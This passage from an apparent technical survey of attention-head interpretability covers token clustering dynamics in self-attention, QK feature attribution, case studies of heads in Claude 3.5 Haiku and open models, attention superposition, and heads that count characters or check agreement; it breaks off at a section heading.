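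The states before collapse are more relevant to a network of finite depth. In *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model*, Geshkovski, Koubbi and colleagues (2024) consider tokens that start in several groups, each narrow compared with its distance from the others. They prove that the tokens in each group come exponentially close together and that the groups then stay apart for a time exponential in $\beta$. In their simulation of five tokens on a circle at $\beta = 4$, two clusters formed by about $t = 9$ and stayed in place until about $t = 356$. For five tokens, $\beta = 4$ is too low to meet the theorem's separation condition, so the simulation suggests that the behaviour is more general than the proof. The clusters later merge, and when $\beta$ is very large, the closest pair merges first.

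The number of clusters that first form depends on $\beta$. By analogy with mean-shift, it should be about the number of peaks in the smoothed density of the starting positions. Rigollet reports that this number grows like $\sqrt{\beta\log\beta}$ for many points drawn from a Gaussian on a line, and that simulations suggest a similar rate on a circle.

Gao, Yang and Chen (2026), in *Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention*, let the number of dimensions grow with the number of tokens $N$. A state with many small clusters then lasts for a time that grows exponentially with $\beta\sqrt{N}$, which they confirmed in simulations with 512 to 2,048 tokens. The tokens therefore collapse if depth goes to infinity while $N$ is fixed, but the clusters never merge if $N$ goes to infinity first. Tokens that started from random positions formed separate clusters only when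 $\beta$ was above a threshold. Below it, they went straight to a nearly uniform state.

The practical worry behind this work is that a model can no longer tell its tokens apart once they have all merged. For a transformer designer, this collapse is a failure, while a few persistent clusters are useful.

### How normalisation and context length change the speed

The original transformer normalised the stream after each layer added its output (post-normalisation). GPT and Llama models normalise only the copy that each layer takes as input (pre-normalisation). To compare the two, Rigollet considers tokens that all have the same inner product $\rho$ with each other. The gap $1-\rho$ eventually shrinks like $e^{-2t}$ under post-normalisation, but only like $1/t^2$ under pre-normalisation.

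The reason is that pre-normalisation lets token vectors grow longer. Once the tokens nearly agree, each layer adds a vector of about unit length in nearly the same direction, so a token's length becomes roughly proportional to $t$. An update of fixed size turns a long vector less than a short one. The equation for the gap $\varepsilon = 1-\rho$ therefore changes from $d\varepsilon/dt = -2\varepsilon$ to $d\varepsilon/dt = -2\varepsilon/t$, whose solution is proportional to $1/t^2$. Between $t = 1$ and $t = 10$, the gap shrinks by a factor of about 66 million under the first equation and 100 under the second.

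*Normalization in Attention Dynamics* (Karagodin, Ge and colleagues, 2025) treats six normalisation schemes in this way, again with identity matrices and no MLP layers. All six have the same attention update but differ in how fast it turns each token. The proof of eventual collapse carries over directly to post-normalisation. For pre-normalisation, it requires no other conditions when there are fewer than $e^\beta$ tokens.

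Long contexts speed up collapse, because small weights on many distant tokens add up to a large share. Some models, including Qwen, counter this by letting $\beta$ grow with the logarithm of the number of tokens $n$. With $\beta = c\log n$ and equal inner products $\rho$ between tokens, Rigollet describes a sharp threshold at $c = 1/(1-\rho)$ as $n$ becomes large. A single attention layer gives all tokens the same output direction if $c$ is below the threshold, while above it each token attends almost only to itself and keeps its direction. Exactly at the threshold, the layer partially mixes the tokens, for example raising an inner product of 0.5 to 0.8. Attention can therefore group some tokens and leave others alone only if $\beta$ is well chosen or the input already contains groups.

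### Learned matrices

An attention head performs blurring mean-shift only if it attends to similar tokens and moves each token towards them. The query and key matrices control which tokens the head attends to, and the value matrix controls how the token moves. Training does not force either condition to hold.

If the key matrix in the three-token example is minus the identity, each token attends most to the token least like it. After one step, the tokens from 0 and 20 degrees land at 119.7 and 118.9 degrees, while the token from 120 degrees lands at 4.3. A second step sends them roughly back. The near pair has merged, but the two groups swap places forever instead of coming together.

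Ordinary language tasks also need heads that attend to dissimilar tokens. In the first section's worked example, the "Nobel" head attends from "Peace" to "Nobel" because the words complement each other, although their vectors start at right angles. Copying from "Nobel" makes the vector at "Peace" more similar to the one at "Nobel", reducing the angle from 90 to about 51 degrees. Greater similarity between tokens therefore doesn't show that a head works like mean-shift.

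A negative value matrix makes tokens repel each other. With the original queries and keys, subtracting half of each average instead of adding it moves the near pair from 0 and 20 degrees to −8.4 and 28.0. On a sphere, repelling tokens tend to spread out evenly. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023) proved in *The Emergence of Clusters in Self-Attention Dynamics* that, without normalisation, a value matrix equal to minus the identity makes all tokens shrink to the origin. For value matrices with a single largest, positive eigenvalue, which they consider closer to those in trained models, the rescaled tokens approach at most three parallel hyperplanes. This is a much weaker grouping than a merger, because tokens on the same hyperplane agree in one direction but can still differ in all the others.

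The collapse proof depends on a quantity that always increases. According to *From Low-Dimensional Chaos to High-Dimensional Dynamics in Self-Attention Systems* (Mireles James, 2026), the standard construction of such a quantity on the sphere requires $W_Q^{\top}W_K$ to be symmetric and equal to the value matrix. Training does not enforce this condition, and almost all matrices violate it.

Mireles James studied three tokens in two dimensions. If the value matrix rotates vectors, the three tokens can merge and then circle together forever. The study also found strong numerical evidence of chaos with other matrices, meaning that tiny differences in the tokens' starting positions grow. The model applies the same matrices at every depth, so the results show what attention can do but not what the varying layers of a trained model do.

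### Causal masking and several heads

Causal masking stops tokens from attending to later ones, so the first token attends only to itself. If the value matrix is the identity, this token never moves. *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (2024) proves that in this case all tokens still collapse to one cluster. The collapse can take a long time. In a simulation, 200 tokens had formed seven clusters by $t = 150$, and these clusters hardly moved until at least $t = 500$.

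For more general value matrices, the same paper conjectured that the tokens end up in two clusters at opposite points of the sphere. *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2026) proved this when the largest eigenvalue is positive and showed that it is generally false otherwise. The result allows the query, key and value matrices to vary with depth, as in a real transformer, but requires the value matrix to be symmetric and have the same eigenvectors at every depth.

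The two clusters lie along the eigenvector that the value matrix stretches most. Their final positions do not depend on which tokens were similar to begin with, so the result supports the clustering view less than it seems to. Repeatedly multiplying any vector by the value matrix and rescaling it would also turn it towards this eigenvector or its opposite. Attention affects which of the two points a token reaches and how it gets there.

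Real layers also have many heads. *Gradient Flow Structure and Quantitative Dynamics of Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2026) points out that the earlier proofs of collapse are for single heads and cannot simply be added together to cover several. Even heads that work in orthogonal subspaces interfere with each other, because each head's output can have a component along the token's current position, and normalisation mixes these components. Koubbi, Geshkovski and Rigollet (2026), in *Homogenized Transformers*, analysed many heads with independent random weights in every layer, as in an untrained model. They found combinations of dimension, context length and temperature that weaken the tendency to cluster.

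### What is left for the MLP layers

Under the assumptions of the mean-shift derivation, a head's output is always a weighted average of existing vectors. The head can pool information about a property that several tokens share, but it cannot add a feature that none of them has, such as "the next word is Prize". On this view, MLP layers must produce any new features. They give identical updates to tokens with identical vectors, so they cannot separate tokens that have completely merged, and any difference that a later MLP layer uses must survive the clustering.

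The theory mostly leaves MLP layers out. Rigollet suggests that one could add them and further heads later "without altering the core behavior", but *The Role of Feed-Forward Layers in Transformer Dynamics* (Maranzatto, Akkoc and Ulukus, 2026) shows that some MLP layers do alter it. The paper treats an MLP layer as a field that pushes each token according to its position on the sphere. A layer with a single neuron and a specially designed activation function can move the tokens arbitrarily close to a chosen point from almost any starting arrangement, whatever the query, key and value matrices are.

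This works if the MLP layer's push is greater than the maximum length to which the value matrix can stretch a unit vector. Attention cannot push harder than that, because it applies the value matrix to an average of unit vectors. Below this strength, some value matrices cannot be overcome by any MLP layer. One example turns every vector by 90 degrees, so attention keeps pushing the tokens sideways out of the target. With a different field, MLP layers can also sort tokens into several chosen clusters. The MLP layers then determine the groups, as long as attention is too weak to disturb them.

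MLP layers can create clusters even when attention pushes tokens apart. Álvarez-López, Geshkovski and Ruiz-Balet (2026), in *Perceptrons and localization of attention's mean-field landscape*, studied infinitely many tokens that repel each other. Attention alone spreads them evenly over the sphere. With an MLP layer added, the stable resting states typically consist of separate points, each shared by many tokens. The repulsion still prevents all the tokens from gathering at one point. On a circle with large $\beta$, no tight cluster can contain more than about 57% of the tokens. These results assume that each neuron's output vector is parallel to its input vector, which need not be true of trained neurons.

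Maranzatto and colleagues tested whether MLP layers are strong enough in practice by comparing the largest push they could find from each MLP layer with an upper bound on the push from attention. The MLP value exceeded the bound in several early layers of nanoGPT, a small GPT-2-style model, and in some middle and late layers of Pythia-410M. In TinyLlama, the MLP value was small in most layers and came close to the bound in the last. The comparison uses the most favourable input for each MLP layer, and their further experiments suggest that MLP layers dominate only in small regions of the space. It is still unclear how often real tokens enter those regions.

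## How a single head groups features

Each head compares tokens in its own small projection of the residual stream, so two tokens can be similar in one head's projection and unrelated in another's. A head's groupings are therefore easier to describe by feature than by token.

### The attention score as a sum over pairs of features

Suppose a sparse autoencoder splits the stream at position $i$ into features, so that $x_i = \sum_a f_a(i)\,v_a + r_i$. Here $v_a$ is the direction of feature $a$, $f_a(i)$ is its strength at that position, and $r_i$ is the remainder, which includes a constant and the autoencoder's error. The attention score is linear in the query-side vector and linear in the key-side vector, so we can multiply it out:

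$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\Big(\sum_{a}\sum_{b} f_a(i)\, f_b(j)\; v_a^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_b \;+\; \text{terms containing } r_i \text{ or } r_j\Big)$$

Kamath and colleagues call this QK attribution. Each term in the double sum is the strength of one feature at the query position, times the strength of another at the key position, times a weight for that pair. The weight depends on the model's parameters and not on the text. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) builds on this point. The terms add up to the score exactly, so one can sort them by size to find the pairs that matter, and often there are only a few. In an example text from *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), one pair of active features interacts much more strongly than any other.

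The same paper splits each query and each key into an average part and a part specific to the token, which gives four terms in the attention score. The two terms with the average key are the same at every key position, so they cancel in the softmax. The other two are a preference for certain keys regardless of the query and a preference for certain combinations of query and key.

QK attribution explains attention scores but does not directly explain attention weights. A token with a high score still gets little attention if another token scores higher, and Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find these higher-scoring tokens. Many models also rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their positions, so the score depends on the distance between tokens as well as on their features.

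### How a key matrix brings features together

Keys have far fewer dimensions than the residual stream's vectors, so a key matrix in GPT-3 sends at least 12,160 independent directions to zero. Two features whose difference lies in the span of those directions produce the same key, even if they are at right angles in the stream.

For a small example, take a three-dimensional stream with one feature per coordinate and the key matrix

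$$W_K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0.2 & -0.2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The query is (3, 0), the text contains one token of each kind, and we leave out the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$.

| Feature of the token | In the stream | Key | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct option in a quiz | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0.2) | 3 | 0.49 |
| Label that fits a review | (0, 1, 0) | (1, −0.2) | 3 | 0.49 |
| Comma | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.02 |

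The first two features are 90 degrees apart in the stream, but their keys are only 23 degrees apart, and this query gives them equal weight. The head still copies from the original vectors. If its OV circuit is the identity and the text contains only the quiz option and the comma, the output is (0.95, 0, 0.05), which shows that the token was a quiz option. Unlike mean-shift, a head can therefore group features when it selects positions and keep them apart when it copies.

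In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) found groups of this kind in Llama 3.1 8B's "filter heads", which attend to the items in a list that belong to a requested category. For each category, they averaged the products of query and key vectors over matching items and subtracted the average over other items. For fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries, a single pair of directions, one for queries and one for keys, captured nearly all the difference. When they projected the vectors onto these directions, the keys formed one cluster per category, and the queries for each category lined up with its keys.

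They also swapped this five-dimensional part of the keys between two items, for example a fruit and an animal. Much of the attention moved to the other item, far more than after a swap in five random dimensions. Some attention stayed on the original item, so these heads also use other information.

This is close to literal soft clustering, with the query selecting a cluster. However, Lee and colleagues supplied the categories themselves, so their method can confirm that a head distinguishes fruits from animals, but not that the head itself uses these categories.

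### Matching a feature with a different feature

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Chris Olah describes some well-known types of head in terms of features. A copying head turns a feature X into say(X), a feature that makes the model produce output that would trigger X. A previous-token head turns X at one position into prev(X) at the next, where prev(X) means "the token before this one was X".

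An induction head continues sequences that have occurred before. After "Harry Potter" has appeared once, it helps predict "Potter" the next time "Harry" appears. Its OV circuit is the same as a copying head's. Its QK circuit pairs the query feature X with the key feature prev(X), so the second "Harry" attends to "Potter", where an earlier head has written prev(Harry). Olah presents these as expected forms, not as measurements.

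Like the "Nobel" head, an induction head thus pairs features that differ in the residual stream. The claim that heads cluster is more informative if it is about the keys, meaning that a query selects tokens that share some property and the head treats them as one kind despite their other differences. If it meant only that the query and key matrices translate the paired features into a common code where they are alike, it would be true of every head, because a high attention score is by definition a large dot product between a query and a key.

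Induction heads in real models do some of this grouping. Kamath and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends with a second "Aunt". The heads that copy "Sally" attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the keys of these heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead.

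With "Aunt Mary Sue", the heads match both by exact name and by category. The query feature "Mary" interacts with the key feature "token after Mary", and the query feature "name of an aunt or uncle" interacts with the same feature in the key. The cross terms are weak, so the attention score is roughly the sum of the two matches.

### Four heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) introduced a tool for studying one head at a time across a broad range of text. The tool combines attention patterns, low-dimensional plots of queries and keys, and QK attributions that use a dictionary of 10 million features. The paper's four case studies differ considerably on whether a head does soft clustering.

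One fuzzy induction head matches line endings by rhyme. In a poem with lines ending in "dream" and "gleam", it attends from "gleam" to the newline after "dream". The strongest pair in the QK attribution is a query feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line and a key feature for a newline after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit is the same as in literal induction and turns "this is a newline" into "say a newline", so only the choice of where to attend is fuzzy. Other fuzzy induction heads match words across languages, or the first item of one list with the first item of another.

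Soft clustering describes well where the head attends, since the head groups line endings with the same vowel, but it doesn't describe the output, because the copied newline contains no information about the rhyme.

Kamath and colleagues first found heads that select the correct answer while studying multiple-choice questions. They asked the model what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. In the heads that move "B" to the final position, "correct answer" features on the key side interact with query features that represent having to answer a multiple-choice question. They also interact with the constant part of the query, so the heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context. To test this, they suppressed the "correct answer" features on option B and added them to A or C, which changed the model's answer.

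These heads select the answer but do not compute which one is correct. The "correct answer" features seem to come from combining features for 1945 with features for the end of the war, though errors in the autoencoder's reconstruction hid the details.

When Luger and colleagues examined one such head on ordinary text, none of its strongest examples were multiple-choice questions. The head seems to find whatever earlier content the model is about to repeat. In a sentiment-classification task and in a dialogue, it uses entirely different features, but they follow the same template. A key feature marks some content as relevant, a query feature indicates that the marked content comes next, and the OV circuit copies it.

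The researchers then passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key matrix and looked for other features with similar keys. The closest were other versions of "this is the relevant content", although they are nearly at right angles to "correct answer" in the residual stream. The researchers found the same pattern on the query side. Sharing a key direction probably does little harm, because the features for different tasks are rarely active together. For example, the multiple-choice query feature never occurs with the sentiment key feature.

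Of the four heads, this one fits soft clustering best, but the evidence is thin. After a random projection to 128 dimensions, any given feature in a dictionary of 10 million would have a cosine above 0.4 with about a dozen others by chance. The evidence therefore depends on the closest features sharing a meaning, which Luger and colleagues checked in only a handful of examples. A plot of the head's queries and keys showed one continuous cloud. The researchers' best guess is that the head has a single behaviour, but they lack a description precise enough to test.

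One early-layer head has three unrelated behaviours. It helps to compute the width of a line by attending from each newline to the previous one. When the model splits a year or a long word into tokens, the head also attends from the later token to the earlier one, such as from "776" to "1" in 1776, or from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". The head's queries, keys and outputs form a separate cluster for each behaviour. The features that align best with a year feature are all about years, unlike in the answer-selection head.

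When the researchers varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. This limit was not visible in the attention patterns or the QK attributions.

We could say that this head has three clusters, though they share only the weights that produce them. Within the year behaviour, the head treats hundreds of different endings as one kind, but "1" and "776" belong together because they are parts of a number rather than because they are similar.

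**Finding the item that does not belong.** A middle-layer head attends from "Madrid" to "Messi" and not to "Modrić", although only Modrić played for Real Madrid. To test this pattern, Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as "all cities in" some country, although one of the five is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any other city.

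In the residual stream, a country and its own cities have a mean cosine similarity of +0.17. After the query and key matrices, with the average country and city subtracted, the mean is −0.47, compared with +0.01 for cities in other countries. The head therefore favours foreign cities mainly by lowering the scores of domestic ones, which the softmax converts into more attention for the foreign ones. If four domestic cities scored −3 and one foreign city scored 0, the foreign city would get 83% of the attention among the five.

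To do this, the head must recognise a group, because its key matrix has to place a country's cities together. But it attends to tokens outside the group, which may have nothing in common with each other, so calling this soft clustering would be misleading. The head resembles the three-token example in which the key matrix was minus the identity.

This head is much harder to interpret on ordinary text. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, it attends from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated word "a", with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had attended from this "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written Zambian features onto the "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08, while the median for 51 other African countries was 0.27. Other examples don't fit this pattern, so suppressing members of the same set is probably only part of what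 the head does.

Luger and colleagues chose these heads because they were instructive, so the four cases are weak evidence of how common each type is. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) has since made the tool available for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models.

### Whether a head is the right unit

*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) estimated that at least 90% of the heads in GPT-2 small have several unrelated roles, so the line-width head is probably typical in this respect. Several heads also sometimes share one role. If a layer spreads behaviours over several heads and so implements more behaviours than it has heads, researchers call this attention superposition, by analogy with features that share dimensions.

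A head can have several roles without superposition. Luger and colleagues point out that a head can write each behaviour in a different direction, and later layers can distinguish the behaviours from that head's output alone. An MLP neuron has only one output direction, so other neurons are needed to determine which of its meanings applies.

*Progress on Attention* (Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues) tested for attention superposition with multitoken transcoders, which, unlike ordinary transcoders, also move features between positions. A multitoken transcoder computes features at the source position, moves each one using its own weighted combination of the original heads' attention patterns, and decodes the result at the destination. The researchers trained these transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. When they restricted each feature to one head, the transcoder usually needed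 two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. Its features were also harder to interpret and more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated.

They called this a moderate update towards attention superposition. Combinations of heads describe the layer better than single heads do, but a set of heads with similar functions could produce the same result. Multitoken transcoders also take the original attention patterns as given, so they cannot explain why a head groups the features it does.

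In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) also learned new attention patterns. They replaced each attention layer with thousands of small heads that each write in a single direction, with only a few active at a time. About 25% of these small heads corresponded to several original heads. One that performs induction for the word "you" was split almost evenly between two heads of Pythia 160M, both of which are induction heads.

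In Llama 3.1 8B, He and colleagues also found units that group numbers. For "36+62=", three units carry the first number to the final position. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers that end in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers that end in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 belongs to all three groups. The units can therefore copy a number by passing on which groups it belongs to. The late MLP neurons in the arithmetic studies respond to groups that look rather similar.

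Another approach is to split the weights themselves into simple parts. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) does this for the matrices of a small four-layer language model, training the parts so that the model needs only a few on any input. The parts of the query and key matrices usually spanned several heads. One query part and one key part, both active on nearly every token, together produced attention to recent tokens in most heads of a layer. When the researchers removed the query part, this attention fell sharply in all the heads that had shown it.

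The head that attended most to the previous token gave it only about 60% of its attention. It also attended to punctuation and line breaks, through a key part that several other heads shared. Another key part responded to "there", "here" and "it". It combined with a query part for verbs such as "is" and "seems" to find phrases like "there is". This is a group of features in the sense of the earlier example, but it belongs to a piece of the weights rather than to a head.

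The heads that attended to recent tokens mostly read from different parts of the stream, so they may share a rule for where to attend because one head cannot carry all the information. That would not require superposition. Bushnaq and colleagues use "superposition" only for cases with more behaviours than heads. In 2026, Luger and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the multitoken transcoders, still knew of no confirmed example in a real language model. They would accept as an example a behaviour that makes no sense in any single head but becomes clear when several are viewed together.

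A task may need fewer heads than a model uses for it. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained an existing model further to favour sparse attention. In one case study, five heads then accounted for 80% of the influence between features, compared with more than forty in the original model.

It is also unsettled how many features a head compares at once. Jermyn and colleagues could not reproduce attention patterns well with a few one-dimensional query-key pairs, and He and colleagues' replacement heads performed much worse with lower-dimensional queries and keys. But *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) found across three tasks that a single pair of directions was usually enough to explain a particular signal. Its method, ACC++, splits a head's $W_{QK}$ matrix into such pairs and records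 what each earlier component writes along each direction. It then removes the most influential of these signals until the head no longer attends to the token in question. The results are compatible because a head can rely on one or two directions in each text and on many across all texts.

ACC++ also shows that a head can do the same job by grouping different features. Head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small copies the name of the person who receives something. In "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the correct name comes second, and the head finds "Kelly" through a feature for the second item in a pair. In "Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", the correct name comes first, and the head relies on more general features for parallel and repeated structures. A language model wrote these descriptions, and by Franco and colleagues' test, only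 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small and 31% in the larger Gemma 2 2B had a description that fitted them better than random text.

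## The view that attention heads compute as well

The best evidence against the claim that heads only copy comes from line breaking. This task is common in training data because emails, court rulings and source code tend to have lines of a fixed width. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts when to start a new line.

To decide whether to start a new line, the model needs the number of characters in the current line, the usual line width and the length of the next word. Its input contains none of these, since a token is only an entry in a vocabulary. One test prompt has lines of up to 50 characters and breaks off after "element with atomic number 13, also called". The last line has 42 characters, and "aluminum" with its space and full stop would bring it to 52, so the model correctly predicts a newline. When the atomic number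 is changed to 50, the model predicts "tin", which fits on the line.

### Counting characters

A head's output is an average, and averaging over more tokens doesn't by itself make it larger, so it isn't obvious how a head could count. Gurnee and colleagues describe a simple solution that uses the newline at the start of the line. Suppose the newline's OV output is zero and every other token's is a fixed vector multiplied by the token's length. The head first gives all its attention to the newline, then shifts the same small share to each new token, so its output grows with the total number of characters.

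A softmax can do this approximately. If the newline's exponentiated score is 100 and every other token's is 1, five tokens with 20 characters in total give an output of 20/105, or 0.19. Ten tokens with 40 characters give 40/110, or 0.36, which is nearly double.

The newline is an example of an attention sink, a token that receives the attention a head does not place elsewhere. Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024), in *Counting in Small Transformers*, show why a sink matters in a related task, where one-layer models output how often each token occurs in a sequence. If a special start token scores as high as a match and all other tokens score far lower, a token that occurs once gives the start token half its attention, and a token that occurs three times gives it a quarter, so the count can be read from the weight on the start token. This method fails without a start token, because the weights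 on the matching tokens then add up to one however many there are.

The heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku are less precise than the simple solution. One head in layer 0 attends to the newline for about the first four tokens of a line. Over those tokens, its output favours counts of 5 to 20 characters over counts of 30 to 80. Further along the line, it spreads its attention over recent tokens and defaults to an estimate of about 40 characters, which it lowers if those tokens are short and raises if they are long. Other heads stop attending to the newline earlier or later.

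Together, five heads in layer 0 predict the character count with an R² of 0.93, accounting for 93% of its variance. Heads in layer 1 combine this estimate with token lengths, and eleven heads from the two layers reach an R² of 0.97. Classifiers that Gurnee and colleagues trained on the stream after layer 1 still had a typical error of five characters.

The model represents the count as a position on a winding curve that lies mostly in six of the stream's dimensions. The curve resembles the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found for numbers. Removing these six dimensions greatly worsened the model's predictions only where the next token was a newline. Replacing the vector for 42 characters in the aluminum prompt with the vectors for other counts changed whether the model broke the line.

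They could also disrupt the count by changing the text. Some of the heads that look for the previous newline also attend to "@@", which marks the start of a section in files that list changes to code. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum prompt, without changing the length of the line, drew attention away from the newline and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 two-character sequences they tried had only a moderate effect. The most disruptive were mainly code symbols, and many of these also changed the heads' attention considerably.

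### Comparing the count with the line width

Each newline token carries the width of the line it ends. The model computes this width in a similar way, with a partly different set of heads that includes the head with three behaviours from the previous section. To calculate how much room is left, the model has to compare this width with the current count. Gurnee and colleagues found that it does so in the QK circuits of what they call boundary heads.

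In the residual stream, the directions for a count and a line width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After a boundary head applies its query and key matrices, the similarity reaches almost 1, and it peaks where the width is slightly larger than the count. The head therefore attends to the newline most strongly when the line is nearly full, whatever its width. A random head from the same layer shows almost no such structure.

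A circle is enough to show how this works. Place each count $i$ at an angle of 6 degrees per character, and each width $k$ likewise. Let the query matrix turn the counts by a further 30 degrees, or five characters, and let the score be ten times the cosine of the remaining angle. A width of 50 then sits at 300 degrees. A count of 40 sits at 240 and moves to 270, which leaves 30 degrees and gives a score of 8.66. A count of 20 in a line of width 30 gives the same score, because the angles are 150 and 180 degrees. In general,

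$$s = 10\cos\big(6^\circ\,(k - i - 5)\big),$$

so the score depends only on the number of characters remaining, $k-i$.

In this example, the head divides its attention between the newline and one other token, whose score is always 8. The table shows the newline's share of attention for this head and for a second head that rotates the counts by 90 degrees, or 15 characters.

| Characters remaining | Weight on the newline, offset 5 | Weight on the newline, offset 15 |
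|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 15 | 0.05 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 0.66 |

The first head gives the same result for 0 and 10 characters, and the second gives the same result for 10 and 20. The two weights together distinguish all five rows.

Claude 3.5 Haiku solves the same problem in the same way. One of its boundary heads produces similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. A second head's output changes most between 10 and 20, and a third's between 5 and 15. The three outputs sum to an evenly spaced curve in two dimensions. When the researchers removed those dimensions, the loss again rose sharply only at newlines. Replacing the vector for the true number of remaining characters with the vector for another number changed whether the model broke the line before "aluminum".

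The rotation would be impossible if the model stored each number as a length along one direction. The score would then be the product of the count and the width, so a count of 40 would score twice as high with a width of 100 as with a width of 50, although the wider line has far more room. Adding a constant component to each vector would fix this, because $(i, 1)\cdot(1, -k) = i - k$. But Gurnee and colleagues give a second reason for the curve, which is that normalisation limits the length of the vectors, making it difficult to space 150 counts along a single direction widely enough to tell them apart despite noise.

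A boundary head's output can't come from the newline alone. The newline precedes the current line, and causal masking keeps information about later tokens out of the newline's vector. Yet the head's output varies with the number of characters remaining, because the head gives the newline more or less attention. The strong claim that heads only copy is therefore false of these heads, which test whether the difference between two numbers falls within a certain range.

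The evidence from other models is less complete. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) used linear probes to look for the character count in seven open models. The probes worked best somewhere between layers 3 and 18. The best R² was 0.79 for Llama 3.1 8B but only 0.36 for GPT-2, which is consistent with the GPT-2 family predicting at most 20% of newlines correctly. However, probes cannot show what produces the count or whether the model uses it, and T-Tech did not look for boundary heads.

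Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, tested whether heads rotate ordered quantities in this way. For code indentation, the effect was 4 to 10 times as strong in Qwen3-4B as in two Gemma 2 models. Qwen's indentation heads also preserved the order of the values (a correlation of at least 0.77), but its heads for number size mostly did not (at most 0.23). Rotation therefore also occurs outside Claude, though models seem to differ in how much they rely on it.

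### Testing whether two things agree

Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" It answered "Yes", and "No" when they replaced "yellow" with "red". They expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and then compare it with the stated colour, but found no clear evidence of the first step. Instead, some heads respond when the object and the colour fit together (concordance heads) and others when they do not (discordance heads).

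As with "Nobel" and "Peace", adding the outputs of two copying heads would not be enough here. The true statements "bananas are yellow" and "tomatoes are red" would have the same combined total as the false statements "bananas are red" and "tomatoes are yellow", so no threshold could accept both true statements and reject both false ones. An attention score can respond to the combination of fruit and colour because it multiplies query features by key features.

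In the concordance heads, "yellow" on the query side and "banana" on the key side together raise the attention score, while "red" and "banana" lower it. In the discordance heads, the signs are reversed. Both types attend from the colour to "banana". The OV circuits of concordance heads turn what they read there into a feature for plausible properties of things, and those of discordance heads turn it into a feature for discordant statements. Later features for correct and false statements build on these and lead to the answer.

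To test this, Kamath and colleagues added a "red" feature to the query side of these heads in the "yellow" prompt and reduced a "yellow" feature. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the model's answer changed to "No". In further tests, scaling the output of one such head could change the answer. Turning "No" into "Yes" took stronger steering than the reverse. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, while a single clear mismatch is enough to reject it.

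The same heads check sums. For "18+5=23?", they attend from "23" to the 5. The important query feature represents numbers that are five apart. In the concordance heads, it raises the score when it interacts with "5" and lowers the score when it interacts with "6", as when the prompt is "18+6=23?". Again, there was no clear sign that the model first calculated 23 or 24. The two types of head also differ in their weights. The eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$ are mostly positive in the concordance heads and mostly negative in the discordance heads. A positive eigenvalue means that a direction raises the score when it is present in both the query and the key.

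Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, found similar heads in four open models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. Each prompt gives a short solution, such as "5+8=13. Thus, Jane has 16 apples", and the model has to say whether it is valid. For each prompt template, fewer than 0.1% of the model's connections were enough to reproduce this behaviour. They include "consistency heads" in the lower and middle layers, which check whether the numbers in the solution match on the surface. Patching a few of these heads controlled the model's verdict.

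The models calculate sums mainly in higher layers, so the result is not yet fully available when these heads check it. When Bertolazzi and colleagues added activations from higher layers to the residual stream in lower ones, the models became much better at finding errors. This supports Kamath and colleagues' view that checking a sum does not require calculating it first. These heads also differ from the main heads in the circuit that Nikankin and colleagues found for calculating sums, which attend to the same position whatever the numbers are.

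Kamath and colleagues also studied a French prompt meaning 'the opposite of "small" is', which the model completes with "grand". A limited set of heads connects features for "small" to features for "large". Query features for "opposite" and key features for adjectives help determine where these heads attend. When the researchers suppressed the "opposite" features, the model became much less likely to say "grand" and began to predict words close in meaning to "petit", such as "faible". Suppressing the adjective features had a similar but weaker effect. These experiments show when the antonym heads attend to "petit", but they don't directly test how the heads turn "small" into "large".

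### Finding the repeated name

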